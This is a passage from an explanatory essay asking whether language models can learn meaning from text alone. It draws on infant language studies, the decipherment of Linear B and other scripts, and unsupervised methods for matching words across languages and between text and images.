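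Helen Keller's story fits joint attention very well, though she may seem to be a counterexample because she lost her sight and hearing before she was two. By her own account, she grasped that things have names when her teacher held one of her hands under a water pump and spelled "water" into the other. In a 2021 essay, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, cited Keller's writings to show that people don't need any particular sense to form concepts. Bender criticised the essay in a 2026 lecture, saying that this does nothing to show that language models are like people, and that the comparison degrades deafblind people.

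Bender and Koller also appealed to Patricia Kuhl's experiments on how babies learn speech. Young babies can hear differences between speech sounds in any language, but between six and twelve months they get worse at hearing those their own language doesn't use. In *Is speech learning 'gated' by the social brain?*, Kuhl gives the example of Japanese babies, who become less able to tell an English *r* from an *l*.

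Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003), in *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy*, tried to reverse this decline. They gave nine-month-old American babies 12 sessions with native speakers of Mandarin, which Kuhl (2017) describes as social play. A control group heard only English in its 12 sessions. The researchers then tested whether the babies could tell Mandarin speech sounds apart. The English group showed the usual decline, and the Mandarin group did not.

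In a second experiment, other babies saw or heard the same speakers and material only in recordings, either on DVD or on audiotape. According to Kuhl and her colleagues, the recordings had no effect. In a University of Washington press release, Kuhl said that babies of this age can pick up the sounds of a new language quickly, "but only if the language is produced by a human".

This is good evidence against the idea that babies learn language just by overhearing it, but much weaker evidence about meaning. The researchers tested whether babies could hear a difference between sounds, not whether they connected any Mandarin word with a toy. In Bender and Koller's terms, the babies who succeeded learned form. The recordings also contained the Mandarin sounds, but the babies who heard them didn't learn from them, perhaps because a screen didn't hold their interest in the same way. A language model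 learns which forms differ and which go together from recorded text, without a live speaker. If the result carried over to models, they should be bad at form, but it is widely agreed that they are good at it.

Recordings are enough for some other kinds of learning. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* describes a study in which babies of eight to ten months regained the ability to tell apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos. In another study, 12-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms after hearing them on a CD at home, although their parents were told not to draw attention to the music. The article also mentions a finding closer to the question of meaning. Babies who watched Baby Einstein videos, which present words in their own language, learned the words only if a parent joined in.

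Kuhl (2008) holds that babies learn statistical patterns in sounds, words and grammar, but that "learning requires more than computation". This doesn't show that every learner needs more than computation, because babies have far less language to work with than a language model does. A ten-year-old has probably heard fewer than a hundred million words, while Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than a hundred thousand times as many tokens. A child who had to find the meaning of "dog" from so few words might well need a parent to look at the dog. The evidence from children doesn't settle whether a learner with trillions of words would need such help.

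## How lost scripts have been deciphered

Bender told Biewald that scholars learned to read hieroglyphs thanks to the Rosetta Stone, and that without something similar a reader could only count words and guess. But people have also deciphered scripts that have no such stone. Their work tests how much outside help a reader needs and what kind.

*The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) sorts such problems by what the reader already knows. Sometimes only the script is unfamiliar, as with English in the Deseret alphabet. Old Persian was nearly such a case. Once Georg Grotefend recognised some proper names in its wedge-shaped signs in 1802, people who knew the related language Avestan could largely understand it. In other cases only the language is unfamiliar, as when an English speaker sees *svgata*. Biewald knew neither the Cherokee script nor the language, and Chadwick notes that experts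 usually thought such a case hopeless without a parallel text.

### Hieroglyphs

The Rosetta Stone, which French soldiers found in Egypt in 1799, carries one decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, including hieroglyphs. Scholars could read the Greek, so they knew roughly what the decree was about. They still didn't know which signs went with which words, or whether hieroglyphs stood for sounds.

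Royal names gave the decipherers of Egyptian hieroglyphs a starting point, because a name sounds much the same in Greek and Egyptian. Egyptian scribes drew an oval ring around the names of kings and queens, and the ringed name on the Rosetta Stone had to be Ptolemy. The French scholar Jean-François Champollion found Cleopatra's name in a ring on an obelisk. Both names contain the sounds *p*, *o* and *l*, and the same three signs appeared where those sounds occur in each name.

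Names reveal sounds but hardly any vocabulary. Champollion could get vocabulary from Coptic, the latest form of Egyptian, which Egyptian Christians wrote mostly in Greek letters and still used in church. In 1822 he studied a much older ring that contained a picture of the sun, a sign he was unsure of and two signs for *s*. The Coptic word for the sun is *re*, so he read the ring as Re-?-s-s, which suggested Ramesses, a pharaoh he knew from ancient historians. He could now sound out Egyptian words and look for similar ones in Coptic. Hieroglyphs therefore fit Bender's account well, but Champollion had far more help than most decipherers get.

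### Linear B

Starting in 1900, the British archaeologist Arthur Evans dug up thousands of inscribed clay tablets at Knossos in Crete. Nobody could read the script, which he called Linear B, or say what language it recorded, and no parallel text has been found. Michael Ventris, an architect, deciphered it in 1952.

Scholars learned a good deal about Linear B before anyone could pronounce a single sign. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Decipherment Process*, the script has 87 signs for sounds, too many for an alphabet and too few for a script with a sign for every word, so it was probably a syllabary, like Cherokee. Other signs stood alone beside numbers, and many were recognisable pictures of a man, a woman, a horse or a three-legged pot, so the tablets were evidently lists. The word before the sum at the bottom meant "total", and a word followed by a picture of a man and the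 number 1 was probably the man's name.

In the 1940s Alice Kober, who taught classics at Brooklyn College in New York, looked for evidence of grammar. She found sets of words that were alike except at the end, such as these three, written here with the numbers that scholars now use for the signs:

- 70-52-12
- 70-52-41-36
- 70-52-41-57

Kober interpreted the differences as grammatical endings. In a syllabary, such endings also provide evidence about sounds. The Italian for "good" is *buono* in the masculine and *buona* in the feminine, which someone writing in syllables would spell *bu-o-no* and *bu-o-na*. The last signs differ but share the consonant *n*. By the same reasoning, signs 12 and 41 probably share a consonant, and so do 36 and 57, though this doesn't show which consonants they are.

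Ventris did this on a larger scale after Emmett Bennett published the tablets from Pylos, a palace on the Greek mainland, in 1951. That August he listed 159 words that seemed to change their endings. He also used scribes' corrections. One scribe had begun a name with sign 38 and changed it to 28, which suggested that the two signs sounded alike, much as the misspelling *atenshun* suggests that *tio* sounds something like *shu*. He compared genders to find signs with the same vowel. The Latin words *dominus*, *bonus* and *servus* end in *-us*, and their feminines end in *-a*. If the language of the tablets worked similarly, the last signs of its masculine words would share one vowel and the last signs of its feminine words another.

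He arranged the signs in a table he called the grid. Signs in the same row seemed to share a consonant, and signs in the same column seemed to share a vowel. Here is a small part of it, with the sounds that the signs turned out to have:

| | First vowel | Second vowel |
|---|---|---|
| First consonant | 73 (*mi*) | 15 (*mo*) |
| Second consonant | 30 (*ni*) | 52 (*no*) |
| Third consonant | 41 (*si*) | 12 (*so*) |

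Ventris could build the grid without knowing any of these sounds. His September 1951 version had five vowel columns and fifteen consonant rows, with some mistakes in it.

Early in 1952 Michael Ventris began to guess the sounds of Linear B signs. He guessed that sign 08 was *a* because it was very common at the beginning of words and rare elsewhere. Plain vowels behave like this in a syllabary, because a vowel inside a word usually follows a consonant and shares a sign with it. He guessed that sign 30 was *ni* by comparison with a related script from Cyprus that scholars had already deciphered.

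Ventris next guessed that Kober's words were place names. Lyons (2024), in *The decipherment of Linear B*, explains that he had noticed the words never occurred on the tablets from Pylos, as one would expect of towns in Crete. The longer forms could then be words for the inhabitants. PRI (2013), an American radio network, compares the shorter and longer forms to "Brooklyn" and "Brooklynite".

Amnisos, the harbour of Knossos, would be spelled *a-mi-ni-so* in syllables. The word 08-73-30-12 began with *a* and had *ni* in third place, so if it was Amnisos, 73 was *mi* and 12 was *so*. Kober's word 70-52-12 then ended in *so*. Its other two signs were in the same column of the grid as 12, so they also ended in *o*, and 52 was in the same row as *ni*, so it was *no*. A Cretan town called ?*o-no-so* was surely Knossos, *ko-no-so*. The grid then gave other sounds without further guessing, such as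 *si* for sign 41, which was in the row of *so* and the column of *ni*.

As Ventris filled in the grid, Greek words appeared. He had expected a language related to Etruscan, and at eighteen he had written that the Greek theory required "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility".

Scholars could now check Ventris's sounds against the meanings they had worked out from the lists. They had identified 70-42 and 70-54 as "boy" and "girl" without being able to pronounce them. With Ventris's sounds, the words became *ko-wo* and *ko-wa*, which match early forms of the Greek words for boy and girl. A stronger check came from a newly discovered tablet that Ventris had not used to work out the sounds. It had the word *ti-ri-po-de*, Greek for "two tripods", next to a picture of a three-legged pot and the number 2. Further along, the words for "four-handled", "three-handled" and "without handles"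 stood next to pictures of matching jars. So many matches would have been very unlikely if the sounds were wrong.

The decipherment of Linear B is still incomplete. According to Judson's *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B*, Ventris had sounds for only about two-thirds of the signs when he announced his discovery on BBC radio, and nearly one-sixth still have no certain sound.

Linear B was deciphered without a parallel text, even though both the script and its language were unknown. Kober and Ventris worked out word endings, groups of related sounds and most of the grid from the way the signs were arranged. A language model gets the same kind of evidence. But Kober and Ventris knew what grammatical endings were from other languages, and to work out what the words meant they needed pictures, town names and a knowledge of Greek as well as the grid.

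### Linear A

Linear A, the older Cretan script from which Linear B developed, shows how the lack of a known related language limits decipherment. The two scripts share about 60 syllable signs, according to the AI Clambake blog post *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026). If the signs kept their sounds, scholars can read much of Linear A aloud, but they don't know the language. They are in a similar position with Etruscan, whose letters come from the Greek alphabet. Chadwick wrote in the 1950s that knowledge of Etruscan was still elementary despite a large collection of inscriptions, because nobody had found a language close enough to explain the words.

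Scholars understand a little Linear A. The word *ku-ro* comes before the sum at the bottom of lists, so it evidently means "total". They could have worked this out without knowing how the signs were pronounced, as others did in Linear B. Sounds are useful when they lead to a language that somebody knows, as they led Champollion to Coptic and Ventris to Greek. Otherwise they are only more form without a known meaning, so a recording of Cherokee would help Biewald about as little as a page of it.

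In June 2026, the blog AI Clambake reported that Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language, and that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim. The blogger, who knows Di Mino socially, notes that an earlier Semitic reading from 1957 never gained wide acceptance. Altuntaş (2026) reports on the archaeology news site Arkeonews that later in 2026 the linguist Brent Davis gave experimental sounds to all 45 signs on the Phaistos Disk, a clay disk from Crete. Davis found that the text could closely resemble Linear A in structure. Even if he is right, he has linked the disk to a language that nobody understands.

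Royal inscriptions may again be helping with a script, this time one from Bronze Age Iran that scholars have been unable to read for over a century. *Mokslininkai priartėjo prie kalbos, kuria niekas nebekalba, iššifravimo* (2026), a Lithuanian news report from Vakarų ekspresas, says the script may be closer to decipherment than ever.

### The Indus seals and the danger of reading too much

On 24 November 2026, a data scientist named Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions of the Indus civilisation, which flourished more than 4,000 years ago in what is now Pakistan and northwest India. They had used the AI assistant Claude. According to National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026), Claude first said that the task was impossible without a Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that Ventris had succeeded without one and asked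 Claude how.

The Indus inscriptions are a much harder case than Linear B. A typical one has about five signs, nobody knows the language, and some researchers doubt that the signs are writing at all. Raj's method assumed that most signs stood for whole words. Claude guessed what each sign depicted, such as a fish, and translated the guess into Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda. It then compared the names that each language produced, and the Old Tamil names were the most plausible. As a control, Raj repeated the test on seals with their signs scrambled.

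Harsha Garlapati, an information architect, ran the same code with Japanese, which has no known connection to the Indus, and found that a seal could be "read" in Japanese too. With five signs and a choice of words for each picture, some name will usually fit. The scrambled seals test whether sign order matters, but they don't rule out that an unrelated language would also fit.

Ventris had less freedom, because once he had decided that sign 12 was *so*, he had to read it that way in every word on every tablet, including tablets not yet dug up. Thousands of strings with the same signs can rule out nearly every reading a decipherer might try, though a single string rules out hardly any. This partly answers Swobe's objection that a string of characters does not contain its meaning.

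### Decipherment by computer

The first programs to decipher an ancient language attempted a simpler task than Raj and Claude did, because researchers specified which known language to use. *A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment* (Snyder, Barzilay and Knight, 2010) deals with Ugaritic, which scholars had deciphered by 1932.

The original decipherers of Ugaritic had no parallel text. They inferred that the script was probably an alphabet because it had only thirty signs, and that the language was probably related to Hebrew because the tablets came from Syria. Hans Bauer, a German cryptographer, identified two letters by comparing their positions in prefixes and suffixes with those of Hebrew letters. Then he guessed that a word inscribed on an axe meant "axe". The inscription linked a word to the object it named, which is as close as an archaeologist is likely to come to a parent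 pointing at a dog and naming it. Bauer was right about the meaning but wrong about the sounds, which a colleague, Edouard Dhorme, corrected.

Snyder and colleagues' program used the Hebrew Bible and a list of Hebrew prefixes and suffixes. They illustrate the method with an invented language that is English written in digits. Suppose three of its words are 15234, 1525 and 4352. The first two both start with 152, then end in 34 and 5. If the language is close to English, those endings might be *-ed* and *-s*, so 3 would be *e*, 4 would be *d* and 5 would be *s*. The third word is then *des?*, probably *desk*, which makes 2 *k*. The other two words therefore start with *?sk*, and they are *asked* and *asks*. The program evaluated many such possibilities at once and favored solutions in which each letter had only one or two counterparts.

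The model in "A Statistical Model for Lost Language Decipherment" correctly matched 29 of the 30 Ugaritic letters to Hebrew letters. It also found the right Hebrew cognate, a word with the same origin, for 60.4% of the Ugaritic words that have one. Only about 29% of the Ugaritic vocabulary had a known Hebrew cognate, so the correct translations covered less than a fifth of all the words.

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, used a neural network and no longer needed the list of Hebrew prefixes and suffixes. The network learns to turn the spelling of a word in the lost language into a likely spelling in the known one. A second program then pairs up the words of the two languages so as to minimise

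Σ *f*(*i*, *j*) × *d*(*i*, *j*)

Here *f*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the program pairs lost word *i* with known word *j*, and 0 if it doesn't. The distance *d*(*i*, *j*) is the number of letters one would expect to change, add or remove to get from the network's spelling to the known word. The program must find a set number of pairs and, in most of the tests, may use each word only once. The network then learns from the new pairs, and the two steps repeat. They tested it on Linear B as well as Ugaritic:

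| Lost language | Known language | Words included | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ugaritic | Hebrew | only cognates | 93.5% |
| Ugaritic | Hebrew | also words without a partner | 65.9% |
| Linear B | Greek | only cognates | 84.7% |
| Linear B | Greek names | also words without a partner | 67.3% |

The last test imitates Ventris's use of place names. The program received 919 Linear B words and 455 Greek names of places, people and gods, so about half of the Linear B words had no match. But it did not have to work out that the language was Greek, which took Ventris and others half a century.

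The researchers also built in knowledge of how languages change, for example that sounds in related words usually keep their order. Accuracy on Ugaritic fell from 65.9% to zero without the rule about order, and to 8.6% without the pairing step. Both projects matched forms with forms, and neither program had information about what a Hebrew or Greek word refers to, so the Hebrew match for a Ugaritic word is a translation only for someone who knows Hebrew.

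Decipherment requires enough text, even when the language is known. *Rashid* (2026) asked a language model to decipher a small sample of 150 passages in disguised Hindi, French, Turkish, Telugu and Polish. The model consistently mistook the first four languages for English and often recognised the Polish. Even when it identified the language correctly, its decipherments scored close to random, below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with the correct text. The study attributes this to the small amount of text and the expertise that such work requires, so it is weak evidence of what a model could learn from a large collection.

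### A civilisation that receives all of English

In a 2023 discussion on the online forum LessWrong, where B333 also wrote about the man and the horse, William Benzon and a commenter called gjm argued about a very large collection. Benzon divides the meaning of words into "relationality", their relations to one another, and "adhesion", their connection to the physical world. Replacing every word with a coloured dot would keep the relationality but remove the adhesion. Benzon thinks language models have only relationality, and that word forms by themselves have no connection to the world. Benzon grants that the models do remarkably well with so little, and does not extend the argument to systems that also have cameras or other senses.

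In reply, gjm imagined a civilisation of people much like us, on another world, who receive everything ever written in English, without the pictures. They know no human language and no particular facts about our world. gjm bet that thousands of them, working for years, would learn most of the language and a great deal about us, whereas they should learn nothing about us if the text had no tie to our world.

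People who couldn't read English would start deciphering it as Kober and Ventris did, by cataloguing the symbols. They would find about thirty basic symbols, spaces, and larger versions of the symbols after full stops. Very short, common words would probably serve a grammatical function. The decipherers could group other words by what comes before them, since some often follow "I" or "you" and others follow "a" or "the".

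Next, the decoders would work out the digits and their order from page numbers, and confirm them with tables of primes. From these they could work out "=" and "<", then the words "number", "odd" and "even" in the surrounding sentences. In physics books they would recognise formulas such as the inverse-square law of gravity, and guess "planet", "star", "year" and "day". A passage about the seasons might add "summer" and "winter". The equation for a simple vibration could lead to "frequency", then to "sound" and perhaps "ear". The equations for light would lead to the spectrum and the names of colours. After that, gjm expected more and more sentences to have only one unknown word, and each word solved would help with others.

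The decoders might not be able to work out everything. For example, without a diagram, they might swap left and right throughout, unless they found a description of a nuclear physics experiment that distinguishes the two.

Benzon asked how the decipherers in the story would find the word for "apple", especially if their world had no apple trees, and how they would recognise "Higgs boson". Benzon thought the story contained "so much hand waving" that there was no reason to believe it, and that a good thought experiment should be simple, like Maxwell's demon. But gjm thought nobody could describe years of work by thousands of people without hand waving.

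Learning what an apple is should not be hard once the decoders can read about trees, colours and food. They could read that it is a round, sweet fruit, often red or green, that grows on a tree. They would then know apples about as well as an English reader knows a fruit they have only read about. The earlier steps are less certain, because no one has ever deciphered a script with so little help. But gjm's decoders would have vastly more text than Ventris did, much of it written to explain things to beginners.

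### What the decoders already know

gjm's decoders can use mathematics as a Rosetta Stone. They have their own tables of primes, so when they find an English one, they already have the same content in a notation they can read. They can use physics in the same way, as long as both worlds obey the same laws.

| | Parallel text | Known related language | Pictures or objects | Experience of a similar world |
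|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hieroglyphs | Greek | Coptic | picture signs | yes |
| Linear B | none | Greek | picture signs | yes |
| Ugaritic | none | Hebrew | an axe | yes |
| gjm's civilisation | none | none | none | yes |
| A model starting to train on English alone | none | none | none | no |

If gjm is right, such readers can learn from text alone what its words are about, and Benzon is wrong to say that word forms have no connection to the world. The decoders would be learning facts about Earth, including the number of days in its year. But they already have a language and have lived through days and years, so they would be doing what Harnad called difficult, not what he called impossible. Benzon makes a similar point about people, whose minds "have life before language".

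A model that has trained on English for a while can use the easier parts of the language to learn the harder ones, as the decoders would. But a model starts without any earlier knowledge to recognise in the text, whereas the decoders learn "year" by recognising something they already knew.

Numbers may be a partial exception, because some text describes text, the only thing a model encounters directly. An article titled "Five Tips" usually lists five tips, and a poem described as a sonnet usually has fourteen lines. A model could therefore learn to connect "five" with five actual things, even if they are only list items. The decoders can move from numbers to planets because they have seen lights moving in their own sky. The model would find the same formulas next to the word "planet" but could compare them only with more text.

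## Matching two bodies of text without a dictionary

gjm's imagined decoders found their way into English through mathematics and physics. Computer scientists have found another way to connect two bodies of text, which uses no formulas and no knowledge of any subject. If people in two countries write about similar things, their words for those things should occur in similar patterns. A program may then be able to pair the words by comparing the patterns, even if nobody has ever translated a sentence from one language into the other.

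### Four words in two languages

Suppose a program has read a great deal of English and a great deal of some other language, and has given each word an embedding. To keep the arithmetic small, let each embedding be an arrow on a sheet of paper. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar arrows. Here are some invented similarities for four English words:

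| | apple | peach | three | tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1 | 0.94 | −0.87 | 0.50 |
| peach | 0.94 | 1 | −0.64 | 0.77 |
| three | −0.87 | −0.64 | 1 | 0.00 |
| tree | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.00 | 1 |

And here are four words of the other language, also invented:

| | dop | kel | mur | sib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dop | 1 | 0.81 | 0.93 | −0.64 |
| kel | 0.81 | 1 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
| mur | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1 | −0.88 |
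| sib | −0.64 | −0.07 | −0.88 | 1 |

Neither table compares an English word with a foreign one, but the two have the same pattern. In English, "three" is the word least like the others, and in the other language it is *sib*. The English word most similar to "three" is "tree", followed by "peach" and "apple". The word most similar to *sib* is *kel*, followed by *dop* and *mur*. So *kel* should be "tree", *dop* "peach" and *mur* "apple".

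There are 24 ways to pair four words with four others. To score a pairing, the program takes the similarity of each pair of English words, subtracts the similarity of their partners, squares the difference and adds up all six squares. The pairing above has the lowest score, 0.008. The next best, which swaps "apple" and "peach", scores 0.27. The method depends on the words having different patterns of similarity, because if two words could trade places without changing the table, two pairings would be equally good.

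Someone who spoke neither language could solve this puzzle and learn that *mur* goes with "apple" without knowing what either word means.

### Turning one language onto the other

Ten words in each language can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so trying every pairing soon becomes impossible as the vocabulary grows. Conneau, Lample and colleagues had 200,000 words in each language in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (2017), so they looked instead for a rotation that would align one language's word vectors with the other's.

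In the example, the arrows for "apple", "peach", "tree" and "three" point to 0, 20, 60 and 150 degrees. Those for *mur*, *dop*, *kel* and *sib* point to 100, 122, 158 and 252 degrees. If the program turns all the English arrows by about 100 degrees, each lands very close to its partner. The same turn also moves words that nobody has paired yet. If "fruit" points to 30 degrees, it ends up near 130, and the program translates it as the foreign word whose arrow is closest to that direction.

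Conneau and colleagues used embeddings of 300 numbers, which another program had learned separately from each language's Wikipedia. Their rotation, W, is therefore a table of 300 by 300 numbers. Finding W is easy for a program that already has some translations. It puts the embeddings of the English words in the columns of a table X, and those of their translations, in the same order, in a table Y. It then needs the rotation that brings WX as close as possible to Y. Mathematicians call this the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution:

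W = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ = YXᵀ

The second equation splits YXᵀ into a rotation, a stretch (Σ) and another rotation, and leaving out the stretch gives the best W. (Rotations here include mirror reflections.) In the four-word example, the best rotation is 100.5 degrees, the average of the rotations the four arrows need.

Without any translations, the method needs an initial guess at W, which Conneau and colleagues got by training two programs against each other. The first classifies an embedding as either a Spanish word or a rotated English one. The second adjusts W to make the first misclassify them. When it succeeds, the rotated English words as a whole lie roughly where the Spanish words lie. The method then picks out pairs of common words that are each other's nearest neighbours, treats them as a small dictionary and applies the Procrustes formula to it.

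One more correction helps. Some words, called hubs, lie close to a great many others and would turn up as the translation of all of them. So the program scores a rotated English word *x* and a Spanish word *y* as

score = 2 cos(*x*, *y*) − r(*x*) − r(*y*)

where r is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r and so loses points.

The researchers tested 1,500 English words per language and counted how often the top-scoring word out of 200,000 was a correct translation. For comparison, they also gave a program 5,000 translated words to start from:

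| English to | No translations given | 5,000 words given |
|---|---|---|
| French | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Spanish | 81.7% | 81.4% |
| German | 74.0% | 73.5% |
| Russian | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| Chinese | 32.5% | 42.7% |
| Esperanto | 28.2% | 29.3% |

The method found the right Chinese word among 200,000 about a third of the time, far more often than chance would, even though English and Chinese share no script. Its mistakes could be strange, as when the researchers translated Esperanto sentences word by word and *mi* ("I") came out as "sorry".

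Languages use different words for the same thing, as Gordon Swobe pointed out, but those words often occur in patterns similar enough for a program to match them.

### Where the method fails

The first languages tested were fairly easy. Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018), in *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, tried the same program on other languages. Translating from English, it got 47% of words right for Polish, 45% for Hungarian and 33% for Turkish, but less than 0.1% for Estonian, Finnish and Greek. Using a larger collection of Finnish text didn't help. Between Estonian and Finnish, which are related, the program got 30% right.

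The texts also have to be about similar things, as Wikipedia's editions often are. When Søgaard and colleagues trained the English embeddings on one kind of text, such as parliamentary debates, and the Spanish ones on another, such as medical documents, accuracy fell almost to zero. Having less text also lowers accuracy, which fell from 81% to 47% on Spanish with only 1.1 million sentences of Wikipedia in each language.

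Some of the failures are weak evidence about what the texts contain. English and Spanish texts that had matched before failed to match when the researchers used a different algorithm to compute each language's embeddings. In roughly one run out of ten, each from a different random start, Estonian, Finnish and Greek did about as well as Turkish. The texts evidently contained the information needed for a match, but the program usually failed to find it.

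Later methods did better but still often failed. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) tested the most reliable one on 15 languages, including Thai and Georgian. It scored zero or close to it for 87 of the 210 language pairs. Given 500 to 1,000 translated words to start from, it never failed and always beat the version without translations. *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2020) returned to using no translations. Earlier methods had got nothing right between English and Japanese, but the new method reached between 14% and 56% accuracy for English paired with Chinese, Japanese, Vietnamese and Thai.

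The Thai result suggests that a computer could use Bender's library of Thai books and a library of English ones to make Biewald a rough Thai–English word list, without using pictures or translations. It would first have to divide the Thai text into words. Some of the list would be wrong, but Biewald could check doubtful words against the sentences they occur in. Bender could fairly reply that the English books are also external help. But they are much weaker help than the Rosetta Stone, because nothing in them matches English words to Thai ones.

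Cherokee would be harder, since there is much less Cherokee text and it probably covers different subjects from the English web. Biewald would have the small advantage that modern Cherokee pages contain ordinary digits. An earlier method that Conneau and colleagues describe used the numbers common to two languages as its first dictionary, and it could get good results from as few as twenty matching words.

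### English in a disguise

A language model trained on several languages can learn to connect them without translations or any instruction to match them. Google trained a version of BERT this way on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. After developers taught it a task with English examples, it could often do the task in other languages.

One explanation was that the languages share pieces of words, such as names and numbers, which tie the rest together. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) found that this was true of a BERT trained only on English, which could pick out names in another language only to the extent that the two languages shared pieces. It scored close to zero when the other language used a different script.

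K, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT*, tested the explanation on models trained on two languages. They made a language called Fake-English by adding a large constant to the code point of every character in the English Wikipedia. To a person, it would look like English written in the Deseret alphabet, with the usual word order but no familiar letters. A person could recover the English by subtracting the constant, but the model couldn't because it received only token numbers, which are unrelated to the code points.

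The researchers trained one model on English and Spanish and another on Fake-English and Spanish. They then taught each model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using English examples for the first model and Fake-English examples for the second. When tested in Spanish, the first model got 72.3% right and the second 70.9%; guessing would give about 33%. The drop was even smaller with Hindi (60.1% to 59.6%) and Russian (66.4% to 65.7%), so shared pieces of words contributed very little.

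To find out what did matter, K and colleagues damaged the training text in two ways. In one test they scrambled the words within each sentence, in both languages. In the other they replaced the second language with random words that kept only their original frequencies:

| Training text | Spanish | Hindi | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-English and the other language, intact | 70.9% | 59.6% | 65.7% |
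| Words scrambled within sentences | 62.5% | 43.1% | 53.6% |
| Only word frequencies kept in the other language | 35.4% | 36.3% | 34.4% |

Bender was right that counting words hardly helps a reader. But knowing which words occur together in a sentence, even without their order, was enough for a good part of the transfer. This was less true of simpler tasks such as picking out names in Hindi, where scrambling the words cut the model's score from 62.9 to 2.9 out of 100.

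A tokenizer may split Fake-English into different pieces from English. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) avoided this problem by giving each of 2,048 English tokens a copy whose token number was 2,048 higher, so "English" and "Fake-English" differed only in their token numbers.

Anthropic has since looked inside a much larger model. In 2025 it reported on how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The report examined features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that respond to a particular kind of content. Some of the same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while others indicated which language to answer in. Claude 3.5 Haiku also shared a larger proportion of its features between languages than a smaller model did.

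So different scripts don't stay separate inside such a model, which supports Jason Resch's complaint that the Cherokee example describes only the lowest level. This is weaker evidence than Fake-English that a model can connect languages by itself, because a commercial model's training text almost certainly includes translations and bilingual dictionaries. A feature that responds to *small*, *petit* and 小 could still just represent three words that are used in the same way, with no link to anything small.

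### Passages and pictures

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the matching from words to whole passages. Many search systems store each document as an embedding, a list of numbers, and different models give the same document completely different numbers. The paper's program, vec2vec, converts one model's embeddings into another's without seeing the passages or any matched pairs. It learned from embeddings of a million passages for each model, with no passage in both sets.

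Like Conneau's program, vec2vec is trained to produce converted embeddings that a competing program can't tell from real ones. It is also trained to recover the original embedding after converting it there and back, and to preserve how similar the passages are to one another. The researchers tested it on new passages in batches of 8,192. When both models read only text, the converted embedding was closest to the right passage's embedding 82% to 100% of the time.

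Vec2vec was less reliable on medical records, where accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the models. Training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. For one pair of models, accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when vec2vec had only 50,000 embeddings from the first model, and to 1% when it had 10,000. A later project, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), attempts the same conversion with simpler, linear transformations.

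Jha and colleagues showed that stolen embeddings can leak information about the text they encode. For some pairs of models, they could recover information from as many as 80% of a set of 50 company emails. Their result is less dramatic for the question of meaning, because they knew that the hidden passages were in English and both models had learned from text that people could read. It is good evidence that separately trained models organise text in much the same way, but they might do so without any connection to the things the text describes.

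Matching words with pictures is a more direct test. Besides the octopus, Bender and Koller described another thought experiment in their 2020 paper, in which a model learns from English text and also receives a huge number of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They thought it unreasonable to expect such a model to answer a question like "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?"

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, tried to make the missing connection between text and images. They used an image model to turn photographs of ten kinds of things, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes, into embeddings, and averaged the embeddings for each kind. They did the same with short descriptions, using a language model. This gave them two tables of similarities, as in the example with apples and peaches.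 In both, cats are closer to dogs than to aeroplanes. A program then looked for the pairing of image kinds with text kinds that made the tables agree best.

The most successful image model was DINOv2, which had learned from images without captions. With its embeddings, as many as 80% of the pairs were correct on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and 100% were correct on a set of sharper photographs of the same ten kinds of things. People had already sorted the photographs in those tests. In a harder test, the program sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into ten groups itself and then matched the groups with the ten words. It gave 51.1% of the photographs the right word, compared with 10% by chance. That was the best result from six combinations of models, and the other five scored between 27% and 45%.

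This is still a long way from a vocabulary. The researchers gave the program its ten words in advance. For larger sets, they picked categories they already knew would match well, and accuracy still fell as the sets grew. One older program found pairings that agreed nearly as well as the best one but got only 38% of the words right. With more than 40 words, Schnaus and colleagues could no longer be sure of finding the best pairing. Some phrases, such as "freedom of speech", also have no obvious picture to match.

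They also report that one of their preliminary results, that correct pairings agree better than scrambled ones, held even for untrained networks. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the data and how networks process it, rather than from anything the models learned.

Even so, the experiment counts against Bender and Koller's second example. A program can use what text and unlabelled photographs have in common to connect the word "dog" with pictures of dogs. This is a first step toward counting the jumping dogs, which is much harder.

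### Could the octopus match its way to reference?

Anders Søgaard, who helped find the failures with Finnish and Greek, thinks that such matching can defeat the octopus argument. People write about things that go together in their experience. Someone describing a hike is likely to use "mountain", "trail" and "camping", so these words end up close together in a language model, as the things do in people's minds. If the words and the things are arranged similarly enough, a learner could match one arrangement to the other, as Conneau's program does with two languages. It would then know which word refers to which thing without anyone having to point at anything.

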